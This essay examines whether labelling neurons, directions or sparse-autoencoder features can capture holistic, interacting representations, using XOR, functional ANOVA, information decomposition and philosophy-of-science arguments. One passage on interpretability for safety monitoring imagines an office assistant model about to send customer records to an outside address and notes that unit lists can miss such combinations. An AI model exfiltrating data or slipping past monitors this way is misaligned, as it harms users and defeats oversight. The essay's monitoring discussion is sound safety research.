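# Can unit-by-unit decomposition capture holistic representations in neural networks?

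## Units, directions and holistic representations

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In much of this work, researchers pick out single numbers inside the network, called units, give each a meaning ("dog snout", "French text"), and describe the network's state at a given moment as a list of the active meanings. Psychologists who study human vision have long argued that people see some things, faces above all, as wholes, so that how a person sees one part depends on the others. If networks also represent some things as wholes, a list of separately labelled units could leave something out.

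Take a network that recognises faces. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied one that turns any photograph of a face into 512 numbers, and it is these numbers that identify the person. Suppose the network recognises someone called Anna. One description of its state goes through the numbers one at a time: this one is high, and it rises with heavy eyebrows; that one is low, and it falls with a narrow chin. Put the entries together and you have Anna. The rival description denies that any such list would do. What marks Anna out is how her brows, eyes and mouth go together, the network registers that combination as one pattern over many numbers, and a researcher who tested each number with eyebrows alone and chins alone would never find it. (Both descriptions are cartoons. Nothing guarantees that a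 real network's numbers respond to anything as tidy as eyebrows.)

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron in an artificial network performs a small calculation in two steps. It computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, then applies an activation function to the sum (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). A common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, the whole network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier ones as its inputs. During training, an algorithm measures the network's errors and adjusts every weight to reduce them. Nobody assigns meanings to neurons during this process, so researchers have to look for them afterwards.

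For any input, each neuron in a layer produces a number, its activation. The layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so the face network's space has 512 axes. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each neuron. The projection onto a direction is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and it measures how far the point lies along that direction. If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 1 and the direction's weights are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the projection is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. A single neuron corresponds to the direction in which its own weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

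*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that gives one number per input and can have a meaning of its own. This includes neurons, directions, the channels of an image network (small detectors that the network applies at every place in the picture) and the features of a sparse autoencoder (discussed below). The paper defines an explanation of a unit as a short text from which a person can tell which inputs will make its value high and which will not. The breadth of the definition of a unit matters because an objection that defeats neuron labels may not apply to direction labels.

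Many networks first cut their input into pieces. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A vision transformer splits a picture into square patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) examines one that divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 patches. Each token or patch has its own activation vector.

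A transformer, the design behind most current language models, updates these vectors layer by layer using attention and multilayer perceptrons. For each position, attention computes how relevant the other positions are and combines their information, weighted by relevance. A multilayer perceptron, a small block of neurons, processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Doshi and colleagues point out that patches in a standard vision transformer can interact only through attention.

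### Concepts as sums of directions

Most labelling of directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. The version that later work usually starts from comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Each concept (they say "feature") has its own direction W, and the activation vector h is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength x:

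h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

In the face network, W₁ might be a direction for heavy eyebrows and x₁ a measure of how heavy they are. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives an even simpler formula, the sum of one vector for each concept in a set. In such sums, each concept's contribution is the same whichever other concepts are present, so the eyebrows contribute x₁W₁ whatever the mouth looks like.

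Different authors give the linear representation hypothesis different strengths. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. They object that the weak version is very hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features the hypothesis covers.

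"Linear" is also ambiguous, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three senses. A concept is linearly separable if a linear probe, a classifier that only weighs and adds activations, can tell whether it is present. It is directional if changing it from one value to another always shifts the activation vector along the same line. A representation is additive if the vectors for simple concepts sum to the vector for the composite, so that "red" plus "square" gives "red square". A network's representations could be linearly separable for every concept tested and still not be additive, and additivity bears most directly on how wholes relate to parts.

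A layer of 512 neurons has space for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have use for far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues is that networks fit in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly. When directions overlap, activating one concept makes others look faintly present. This interference does little harm as long as few concepts occur at once, and activation functions can filter some of it out. Superposition also means that a single neuron will often be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things. Such neurons are hard to label accurately, though it may still be possible to label directions well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, because neurons can become polysemantic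 for other reasons.

If the directions outnumber the neurons, researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct the activation vectors of the network under study. It learns a large set of directions, called atoms, and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them, with the thousands of others set to zero. Training rewards close reconstructions and penalises the use of many atoms at once. Researchers then label each atom by looking at the inputs that activate it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical paper, warns that a good reconstruction does not show that the activation pattern consists of these atoms, since the same vector can also be written as a sum of different ones.

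### Distributed codes and holistic codes

A code is distributed when many neurons together represent one concept and each neuron helps represent many concepts. The idea is decades old. Geoffrey Hinton wrote that the units of such a code "may have no particular meaning as individuals", and *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) cites him in arguing that there is no prior reason to expect single units to be meaningful. But a distributed concept can be quite easy to find. If a smile raises the activations of neurons 3, 90 and 411 by fixed amounts, no single neuron means "smile", but one weighted sum of activations can detect it, and a researcher can subtract those amounts from the activation vector without disturbing anything else.

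In a holistic code the parts interact, so a list of their separate contributions is not enough. Suppose we combine two pairs of eyes with two mouths to make four faces, and record one unit's response to each. Swapping the eyes raises the response from 1 to 4 with the first mouth and from 3 to 6 with the second. The increase is 3 both times, so a list with one entry for the eyes and one for the mouth is enough. If the response to the last face were 9 instead of 6, the same swap would add 3 with the first mouth and 6 with the second, and the eyes would have no single contribution. Neuroscientists apply this test to living cells. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* (2023) scores each cell by how much the effect of one cue changes with the other cue.

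Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, write the same idea as an equation for words in a language model:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

The average vector M of a word i (say, "walk") in a grammatical class c (say, verb) is the sum of four terms: the grand average μ; α, what "walk" adds in either class; β, what verbs add in general; and γ, the remainder specific to "walk" as a verb. In this account, "holistic" refers to γ. In the face example, where the total is 9, μ is 4.25, the second pair of eyes adds 2.25 and the second mouth adds 1.75. These sum to 8.25, and the remaining 0.75 is the interaction, γ. If γ is zero for every combination, the code is a sum of parts, however many neurons it spreads over.

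Neuroscientists describe this contrast as linear versus nonlinear mixed selectivity. A cell has linear mixed selectivity when it responds to several features and its response is the sum of its responses to each one, as in the model network of *Cooperative coding of continuous variables in networks with sparsity constraint* (2025). Such a code is distributed but not holistic. If the features combine in any other way, the selectivity is nonlinear, which *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) also calls conjunctive coding. Vision researchers use narrower terms. Doshi and colleagues call a computation "configural" if the exact arrangement of the parts affects how an object looks or what it seems to be. In studies of people, "holistic" often refers to something more specific, such as the composite face effect, in which the top half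 of a face becomes harder to recognise when joined to the bottom half of someone else's.

People often conflate "distributed" with "holistic". Freiesleben contrasts the view that single units hold concepts with the view that networks store them "holistically", by which he means spread across units. The review *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* (2012) describes two ways a brain could recognise a face. It could have a dedicated neuron for each known face, or it could use a pattern across a population of neurons, each of which one could imagine as standing for an archetypal face and responding by degree of resemblance. This contrast differs from the one between the two descriptions of Anna. The population pattern could be a plain sum of parts, if each neuron adds up resemblance feature by feature. The dedicated neuron almost has to involve interaction between features, since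 it must respond to one combination of them but not to faces that share most of them.

In *Distributed Representations* (2023), Olah argues that four codes for coloured shapes differ in two independent ways. The neuroscientist Thorpe had placed these codes on a single scale from local to distributed.

| | The code's features are separate colours and shapes | The code's features are colour–shape pairs |
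|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | "Semi-local": a neuron for green, another for square | "Local": a neuron for green squares |
| Features share neurons | "Semi-distributed": neurons A and B together mean green, D and E together mean square | "Highly distributed": four neurons, with a different on–off pattern for each coloured shape |

The code with a neuron for green squares stores only combinations, even though it looks the most atomised of the four and every one of its neurons would get a perfect label. A single unit can therefore represent a whole, and a code that spreads everything across shared neurons can still consist of separate parts.

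### Reading out, construction and use

Whether unit-by-unit decomposition can capture holistic representations is therefore three questions, about how the representations are read out, constructed and used. The answer may be yes to one and no to another for the same network.

A whole-pattern property, such as "these eyes with this mouth", can be read out if some unit or direction tracks it. A holistic code can contain such a unit, as the green-square neuron shows. The linear representation hypothesis also allows this. Elhage and colleagues stress that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. Earlier layers may therefore combine the parts in any nonlinear way, as long as the result is represented along a direction. However, a successful readout can suggest structure that is not there. Olah notes that in the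 code with one neuron per pair, a linear probe for "red" would work by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. He still thinks it wrong to credit that code with a feature for red.

Construction concerns whether the labels explain how the network derives the property from the parts. Labeling a unit "Anna's face" identifies what can be read out from it, but doesn't explain that derivation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into components, describing what each one does, and then testing the descriptions. They object that sparse autoencoders and related methods decompose the activations that go into and come out of a network's mechanisms, but leave the mechanisms themselves undescribed. The objection is especially strong for holistic properties, because the step that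 needs explaining is an interaction between parts, which a list of active parts doesn't describe.

A network's activations can contain information about a property that the network doesn't use, meaning that the information makes no difference to the output. Lee and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the formation of a representation with its use. A probe can demonstrate formation, but demonstrating use takes an intervention, in which the experimenter changes the representation and checks whether the output changes to match. Freiesleben likewise sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

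Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals, and Barez and colleagues think that looking inside a model is most needed to detect intentions that its output hides, such as deception, and to verify that it lacks some capability. Someone who does this with unit labels checks a list for anything alarming. Suppose an office assistant model has active units for "customer records", "email" and "outside address". Each is routine, but together they could mean that the model is about to send the records to that address. If a correctly labelled unit tracks this combination, the reader will see it. Without such a unit, the list may look the same in the harmless and harmful cases, so a list with no alarming labels is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. A good readout of the combination would be enough to raise the alarm. Explaining how the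 model arrived at the plan requires an account of how it constructed the representation, and anyone who hopes to stop the email by switching the unit off needs to know that the model uses it.

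## What a sum of separate parts can and cannot express

In the example of the four faces, one number, γ, held everything that a list of parts would miss. Real inputs have more than two parts, which can interact in many more ways. Statisticians write all of these out with functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), which splits any function of several parts into a constant, a term for each part, a term for each pair, and so on. For a unit whose response F depends on the eyes x₁, the mouth x₂ and the chin x₃, this gives

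F = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + f₁₃(x₁, x₃) + f₂₃(x₂, x₃) + f₁₂₃(x₁, x₂, x₃)

A function is additive if it contains only a constant and single-part terms. Terms that depend on two or more parts are interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate the terms. The interaction between eyes and mouth, f₁₂, is the average of F over all the chins with the eyes and mouth held fixed, minus f₀, f₁ and f₂.

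Additive functions need not be linear, so a network could process each part in an elaborate way and still produce a sum of separate parts. The term f₁ can be any curve. A response that rises with the size of the eyes and then falls again is still additive, as long as the mouth and chin don't alter the curve. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) mentions generalized additive models, a family of statistical models that consist of one such curve per feature.

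Whole activation vectors can be additive as well. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, generated pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of the two together, and ran all three through a vision transformer. The sum of the two single-object vectors was close to the vector for the joint picture. Across ten such examples, the sum was reliably more similar to the joint vector than the single-object vectors were to each other, while sums of raw pixels showed no such difference. This supports decomposition, but an elephant next to a ball is an easy case because neither object changes much how the other looks.

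### Exclusive-or

On many staircases, a switch at the top and another at the bottom control the same light. Flipping either one changes the light, so it can be wired to come on when exactly one switch is up, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). With 0 for down and 1 for up, XOR is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose someone sets each switch by tossing a fair coin. The light is then as likely to be on as off, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the first switch is down, the light is on only if the second is up, and if the first is up, the light is on only if the second is down. Either way, the light is still equally likely to be on or off, so the first switch alone gives 0 bits of information about it. The same is true of the second. Together, the two switches determine whether the light is on, so they give 1 bit. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep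 Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses XOR in the same way to illustrate information that comes only from considering parts jointly.

As a formula,

XOR(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂

The XOR of two bits can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. This is 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when only one bit is 1, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. The product is an interaction between the bits, and every formula for XOR needs an interaction. An additive function has the form g(x₁, x₂) = c + a(x₁) + b(x₂), where a and b can be any functions. Then g(0,0) + g(1,1) must equal g(0,1) + g(1,0), because both sums equal 2c + a(0) + a(1) + b(0) + b(1). For XOR, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2.

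The formula seems to give each switch its own contribution, even though neither carries any information alone. This is because it measures everything against a baseline of 0. If we use averages over the coin tosses instead, the constant is ½, both single-part terms are zero, and the interaction is −2(x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which is always +½ or −½. The two versions describe the same function. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that a functional ANOVA always exists but is not generally unique, and for XOR the choice of version can change what a researcher concludes about each switch. A researcher who blanks out one part at a time is measuring from a baseline and may report that each switch "adds 1", while one who averages will report that neither adds anything.

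Correlated parts add a further problem, because an interaction found by one version of the recipe may reflect the data rather than the function. This version averages only over the values of x₂ that occur with the given x₁. Suppose F is x₁ + x₂, and the two bits always match in the data. Then knowing that x₁ is 1 implies that F is 2, so each bit gets credit for both, and a pair term of −1 is needed to cancel the double counting.

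### How one layer makes XOR readable

Linear models always fail on XOR, as Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, a set of university lecture notes, tells students before introducing the standard remedy, a hidden layer of two ReLU units. One choice of units that works is

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
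| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is now the projection onto a direction in the hidden layer, with weights 1 and −2, although no direction in the input layer gives XOR. h₂ is above zero only when both bits are 1, so for bits it equals the product x₁·x₂. Because the hidden layer computes this product in a separate unit, a weighted sum of the hidden units is enough to give XOR.

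Good labels for h₁ and h₂ are "how many switches are up" and "both are up". Neither unit represents "exactly one is up", but the direction h₁ − 2h₂ does, and a researcher who found it could label it correctly and predict the light every time. A property can therefore be holistic in one layer and an ordinary direction in the next. But the label "exactly one is up" doesn't show that the network counts the switches that are up and subtracts twice whatever exceeds one. To learn that, the researcher has to look at the weights going into h₁ and h₂ and at the cutoff of the ReLU in h₂, where the two switches interact.

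Whether a property looks holistic can also depend on how the researcher phrases it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained on the board game Othello. They trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes made many errors, whereas small non-linear networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. Later researchers tested whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, and linear probes could read that. Converting ownership to colour takes an XOR-like step, because a piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. The model had a direction for ownership, so a probe for colour had to combine it with whose turn it was.

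A probe that partly succeeds on XOR may have found a simpler rule instead. For example, the rule "at least one switch is up" can be read from the inputs along a single direction, and it agrees with XOR in three cases out of four. A commenter on the online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* makes this point about language models, where linear probes sometimes seem to read the XOR of two unrelated features. Another commenter tried to replicate the finding on a different model. They got above 90% accuracy on the separate features (which of two names came first, and whether a product review was positive) but at most 75% on their XOR, which is no better than the simpler rule.

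Even a genuine XOR direction might arise by accident. One suggestion in the same discussion is that a model computes feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, because the two compete for the same components. If the difference is systematic, a probe can use it to recover the XOR, even though the model itself does not use the XOR.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Suppose you send a friend an encrypted letter and, separately, a letter with the key. Your friend needs both to read the message. If you send two plain copies instead, either one is enough. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) use these cases in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* to illustrate a distinction that Shannon's information theory struggles to make. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to make it by dividing the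 information that several sources carry about a target into redundant information, which each source provides by itself; unique information, which only one source provides; and synergistic information, which the sources provide only in combination.

For two sources the pieces have to satisfy three equations:

- information from source 1 = unique to 1 + redundant
- information from source 2 = unique to 2 + redundant
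- information from both = unique to 1 + unique to 2 + redundant + synergistic

For XOR with fair coins, the left sides are 0, 0 and 1. In every measure with non-negative pieces, the first two equations force the redundant and unique pieces to zero, which leaves 1 bit of synergy.

XOR is unusually well behaved, though. There are four unknowns and only three equations, so in most cases somebody has to fix one of the unknowns, usually by defining redundancy. Take AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. With fair coins, each input alone gives 0.311 bits about the answer and the two together give 0.811. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare what several measures make of this. Their values for redundancy, put into the three equations, give the following amounts in bits:

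| Measure | Redundant | Unique to each input | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| I_dep | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA, I_min and MMI | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

The equations fix redundancy minus synergy at −0.189 bits, so any increase in redundancy means an equal increase in synergy. Depending on the measure, the synergy in AND ranges from 0.189 bits to more than two and a half times that. Van Santen and colleagues consider both ends of the range defensible, because the three totals do not determine whether the 0.311 bits in one input are the same content as the 0.311 bits in the other.

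Researchers disagree about what counts as "the same content". Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and no consensus. Much of the argument goes back to a simple system in which the sources are two independent coins and the target is the pair of results. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns this system 1 bit of redundancy. Critics thought this absurd because the coins are independent, and complained that the measure compares amounts of information regardless of what the information is about. Defenders of redundancy in this case reply that the target is a single variable with four possible values, A, B, C and D, and that each coin rules out some of them. Two independent coins can rule out the same value, and on this view that counts as shared information.

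A better definition may not settle it, because some of the properties people want from one are incompatible. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that three requirements can't all hold: no piece is negative, redundancy obeys a chain rule for targets made of several variables, and relabelling the values changes nothing. Each extends a basic property of ordinary information theory. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, are enthusiastic about the framework but accept that no measure is best in every case and that users have to choose one to suit their data and problem. A synergy figure, including those published for language models, therefore means little unless the measure is named.

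Synergy also depends on how the inputs are distributed, even when the function and the product in its formula stay the same. Suppose the second switch on the staircase is up only one time in ten. The first switch alone then predicts the light quite well, providing 0.531 bits, and the synergy drops to 0.469 bits.

Finally, synergy depends on what counts as a part. In the small network above, h₁ alone determines the answer, since the light is on exactly when h₁ is 1. The other unit, h₂, gives 0.311 bits about the answer, all of it already available from h₁. The inputs therefore have one bit of synergy while the hidden units have none, even though a linear readout still needs both hidden units because a weighted sum can't single out the middle value of h₁. A researcher who measured synergy only in the hidden layer would miss that the network had combined the two inputs.

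### Too many wholes for a unit each

If a network can represent a whole as a direction, it might be able to do so for every whole it could encounter. Suppose faces differ in only 20 yes-or-no features, such as heavy eyebrows or a narrow chin. That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible faces, and ten more features would give over a billion. A layer of 512 neurons can't have a separate neuron for each face.

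A layer might still have a direction for each of the million whole-face features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that storing features as a sum of directions does not guarantee that a weighted sum of activations can recover how strongly each one is present. But they prove that the number of features a layer can both store and recover in this way can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, provided that few features are active at once. For m features with at most k active, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough, and no arrangement can do much better. (If the reader can use a non-linear method, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to k rather than k².) In a picture of one face, exactly one of the whole-face features is active, so k is 1 and storing them all takes relatively few neurons.

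A separate ReLU detector for each face, firing only when all 20 features have the right values, would be hard to build. It would take 1,048,576 ReLUs to cover every face. Each would also need training, and a detector for a face that never appeared in training would have no examples to train on. People and networks can handle combinations they haven't met before, so a network that does this must reuse structure across wholes.

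A representation can reuse parts and still include interactions between them. A function of 20 yes-or-no features that includes every pair term but nothing higher needs 211 numbers: one constant, 20 for the single features and 190 for the pairs. Listing its value for each face would take over a million. Higher-order interactions can be compact too. The parity function, which extends XOR to many bits, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are 20 independent fair coin flips, any 19 of them give no information about the parity, so a decomposition by averaging contains only the constant and the 20-way interaction. But a network can compute parity by taking the XOR of the first two bits, then the XOR of that result with the third, and so on. This takes 19 copies of the same small circuit, or 38 ReLUs in total. Tensor products, which multiply a vector for a role by a vector for whatever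 fills it, also build many wholes by one rule.

So the counting argument rules out a separately built detector for every whole, but it still allows much holistic processing. It also suggests that the useful thing to find in a network is often the reused rule, which a list of the wholes it produces wouldn't show.

### The detector that always exists

Mathematically, a decomposition can always include any whole, because we can define a detector that outputs 1 when the whole is present and 0 otherwise, label it, and add it to the list. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* notes that the last term of a functional ANOVA, which depends on all the parts together, always makes the decomposition exact. That term can absorb whatever the smaller terms missed. For the 20-feature faces, though, it might be a table with 1,048,576 entries, which would tell a reader very little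 about how the network works.

Researchers who match networks to algorithms run into the same problem. They choose a map from a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm, copy the activations for one variable from one run into another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also tested this on language models with random, untrained weights. Such models can't work out which person in a sentence is the indirect object, yet the maps reached 100% agreement with an algorithm that can, so the solution clearly came from the maps.

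Sutter and colleagues note that restricting the map to linear functions removes the problem. A linear map can combine activations but can't compute an XOR, so any XOR it finds was computed by the network. But it will miss anything the network represents in another form, such as along a curve, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex the map should be allowed to be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) accepts that a mere mapping is enough for a network to implement an algorithm in a minimal sense, but denies that it is enough for a good explanation. Its main example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm judges whether the shapes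 match, judges whether the faces match, and then compares the two judgements. If the child is using it, she should also cope when up and down arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. A lookup table that covers only shapes and faces would fit her original answers equally well but would not predict how she responds to arrows.

Neural networks can learn this puzzle too. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier work in which researchers looked inside such a network for the algorithm's intermediate judgements. The researchers could not match these judgements to groups of neurons, but they could match them to directions by rotating the activation space, without needing a more elaborate map. There is some evidence that such findings help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict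 how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison with the price given in Turkish lira.

Like Freiesleben, Geiger and colleagues require a representation to carry information that the network uses. They add a third condition, that the representation must be able to be wrong, which a made-to-order detector tends to fail. Suppose a unit tracks whether the two faces match, but the network treats one pair of different faces as a match and then gives the wrong answer. If the unit means "match", its error explains the network's error. A researcher could redefine the unit as "match, or this one odd pair", which fits the activations perfectly, but then nothing has gone wrong inside the network and its wrong answer is unexplained.

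*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks that researchers use on language models to test the other two conditions. One retrains the probe on random labels for words. If the probe does about as well on those, its success on the real concept may come from memorisation. The other, from Elazar and colleagues, removes the direction the probe found and measures how much the model's performance drops.

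The staircase network passes this second check. Its output is the hidden layer's projection onto the direction with weights 1 and −2, so removing that direction from the hidden layer makes the output 0 for every switch setting. A researcher can also define an XOR detector on the raw switches that is right just as often, but it exists only in the researcher's program, and the network doesn't use it.

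## Arguments over whether interacting parts can be studied one at a time

The staircase network combines its inputs and can still be cleanly explained one unit at a time, but it has only two hidden units. Some philosophers of science think this kind of explanation fails in systems with very many parts that all influence one another, and a version of their argument is now part of the debate about AI.

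### The holist argument

Burnston, in *Getting over Atomism* (2021), finds the same reasoning in several writers on the brain. In outline, it goes like this:

1. In a complex system, what a part does depends on its context: on events outside it, on the timing of its exchanges with other parts, and on the layout of the network.
2. To decompose a system is to find out what each part does by itself and then explain the system's behaviour from those separate jobs.
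3. So complex systems can't be decomposed, and something else has to explain them.

The alternative to decomposition is usually a description of the whole. Rathkopf, one of Burnston's opponents, favours measures of a network's layout, such as how many of the shortest routes between other points pass through a given point. None of these writers denies that brains have parts, and they accept that decomposition works for simpler systems.

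Premise 1 is empirical. A researcher can test it by working out what a part does in one setting and checking whether that description holds in others. Premise 2 is a claim about what decomposition requires, so no recording from a brain could refute it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott apply the argument to AI in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They criticize attempts to reverse-engineer models into neurons and circuits (groups of connected neurons that perform a task together). They compare AI models to the weather, living things and minds. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain someone's actions by adding up every neuron's contribution. All of these systems have huge numbers of components with weak nonlinear connections, and properties that appear only at a certain level of complexity.

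The comparison with weather forecasting supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. Forecasting programs ignore individual molecules, but they divide the atmosphere into cells and compute how each affects its neighbours. Biologists similarly explain bodies in terms of organs. So the smallest parts of a system may be the wrong ones to study even when larger parts are useful. Whether a neural network has useful parts somewhere between its weights and its overall behaviour is an empirical question that a comparison with weather can't settle.

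Hendrycks and Hiscott also make an argument that doesn't depend on analogy. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. They suggest that if a paragraph captured the model, a far smaller model could probably do the same work. A summary also tends to omit rare cases, where the risks often are. Researchers could test this argument by looking for short descriptions that also predict the rare cases.

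They also cite the field's record up to May 2025. In one example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset. This fits the context dependence that premise 1 describes, although a neuron with several unrelated meanings would produce the same result. They add that models often keep most of their behaviour when entire layers are removed, and infer that the organisation of the components matters more than the components in isolation. But if two units do the same job, removing either one changes little, even though each has a definite role. Removing suspected duplicates together would help show whether duplication explains the result.

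Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that go with, say, honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. When such a pattern is a direction, it is also a unit in the broad sense used by Oikarinen and colleagues. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore object to labelling neurons and circuits, and much less to labelling itself. If an "honesty" direction had the same effect in every context, that would support their method but weaken the holist argument.

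### Parts whose jobs change

Burnston accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2. He calls the view behind premise 2 atomism: a part's function can be specified with little reference to the rest of the system, and explanation runs only from the functions of parts to the behaviour of the whole. He agrees that context dependence refutes atomism, but argues that decomposition requires only that we can say what each part is doing within a given context, and that different parts change their functions in different ways as the context changes. He calls this weaker view contextualism.

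He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of flocking birds, where each bird steers towards the average heading of its neighbours. They point out that nobody could discover this rule by studying one bird. That's true, but the rule still describes what each bird does in response to its neighbours.

Burnston's main examples come from the brain. Textbooks give the visual area MT one job, the analysis of motion. Yet its cells also respond to depth, their responses predict an animal's judgements of depth, and electrical stimulation can alter those judgements. Nor can we split MT into a motion group and a depth group, because 94% of its cells respond to both. (A cell with two jobs need not be holistic in the sense of γ, since its two responses might simply add.)

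If one group of cells has several functions, something must determine which one it performs at a given time. Burnston suggests multiplexing. The electrical activity of the tissue around a cell rises and falls in rhythms, and the cell's firing can be tied to a particular rhythm or to a particular point in its cycle. The same cells could send different messages by firing in step with different rhythms, much as radio stations share the air by using different carrier frequencies.

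Canolty and colleagues studied how the activity of cells in the motor cortex of monkeys depends on the task. The monkeys either reached for a target or moved a computer cursor by brain activity alone, through an electrode placed over cells that also took part in reaching. The researchers measured how each cell's firing varied with the background beta rhythm, at about 12 to 30 cycles per second. A given cell showed one pattern during reaching and another during cursor control, and each pattern returned when the monkey went back to that task. The cells' activity therefore depended on context, as holists claim, but we can still say what the cells were for in each task.

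The other two cases involve several brain areas at once. When people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, the beta rhythms of their parietal and prefrontal areas synchronised before they responded. The strength of the synchrony predicted whether they would be right but not which answer they would give. Siegel and colleagues concluded that these areas maintain the evidence, while other areas perceive the motion and prepare the movement. In a study of memory, people who had driven around a virtual town recalled either which shops were close together or the order in which they had visited them. The same three regions synchronised for both, at 1–4 cycles per second for distance and 7–10 for order. The researchers used the measures of network layout that Rathkopf recommends, and from the results they assigned one region, the medial temporal lobe, the specific function of coordinating the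 rhythm for the others.

These cases show that people can decompose a system full of interactions, at least coarsely. Burnston concedes that most of the studies are correlational, though he cites one in which interrupting the synchrony between two areas of rats' brains impaired memory formation. The functions identified mostly belong to regions or populations. In the motor cortex study, "moving the cursor" describes what the whole group of cells was doing, and no single cell is assigned its own function.

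If we can explain a part only by including its surroundings, we may also have to include the surroundings of those surroundings. Hüttemann and Love, two critics of this kind of reply, suggest that the explanation might have to keep expanding. Burnston grants that some systems could be that tightly integrated, and says that we can find out only by investigating the particular system.

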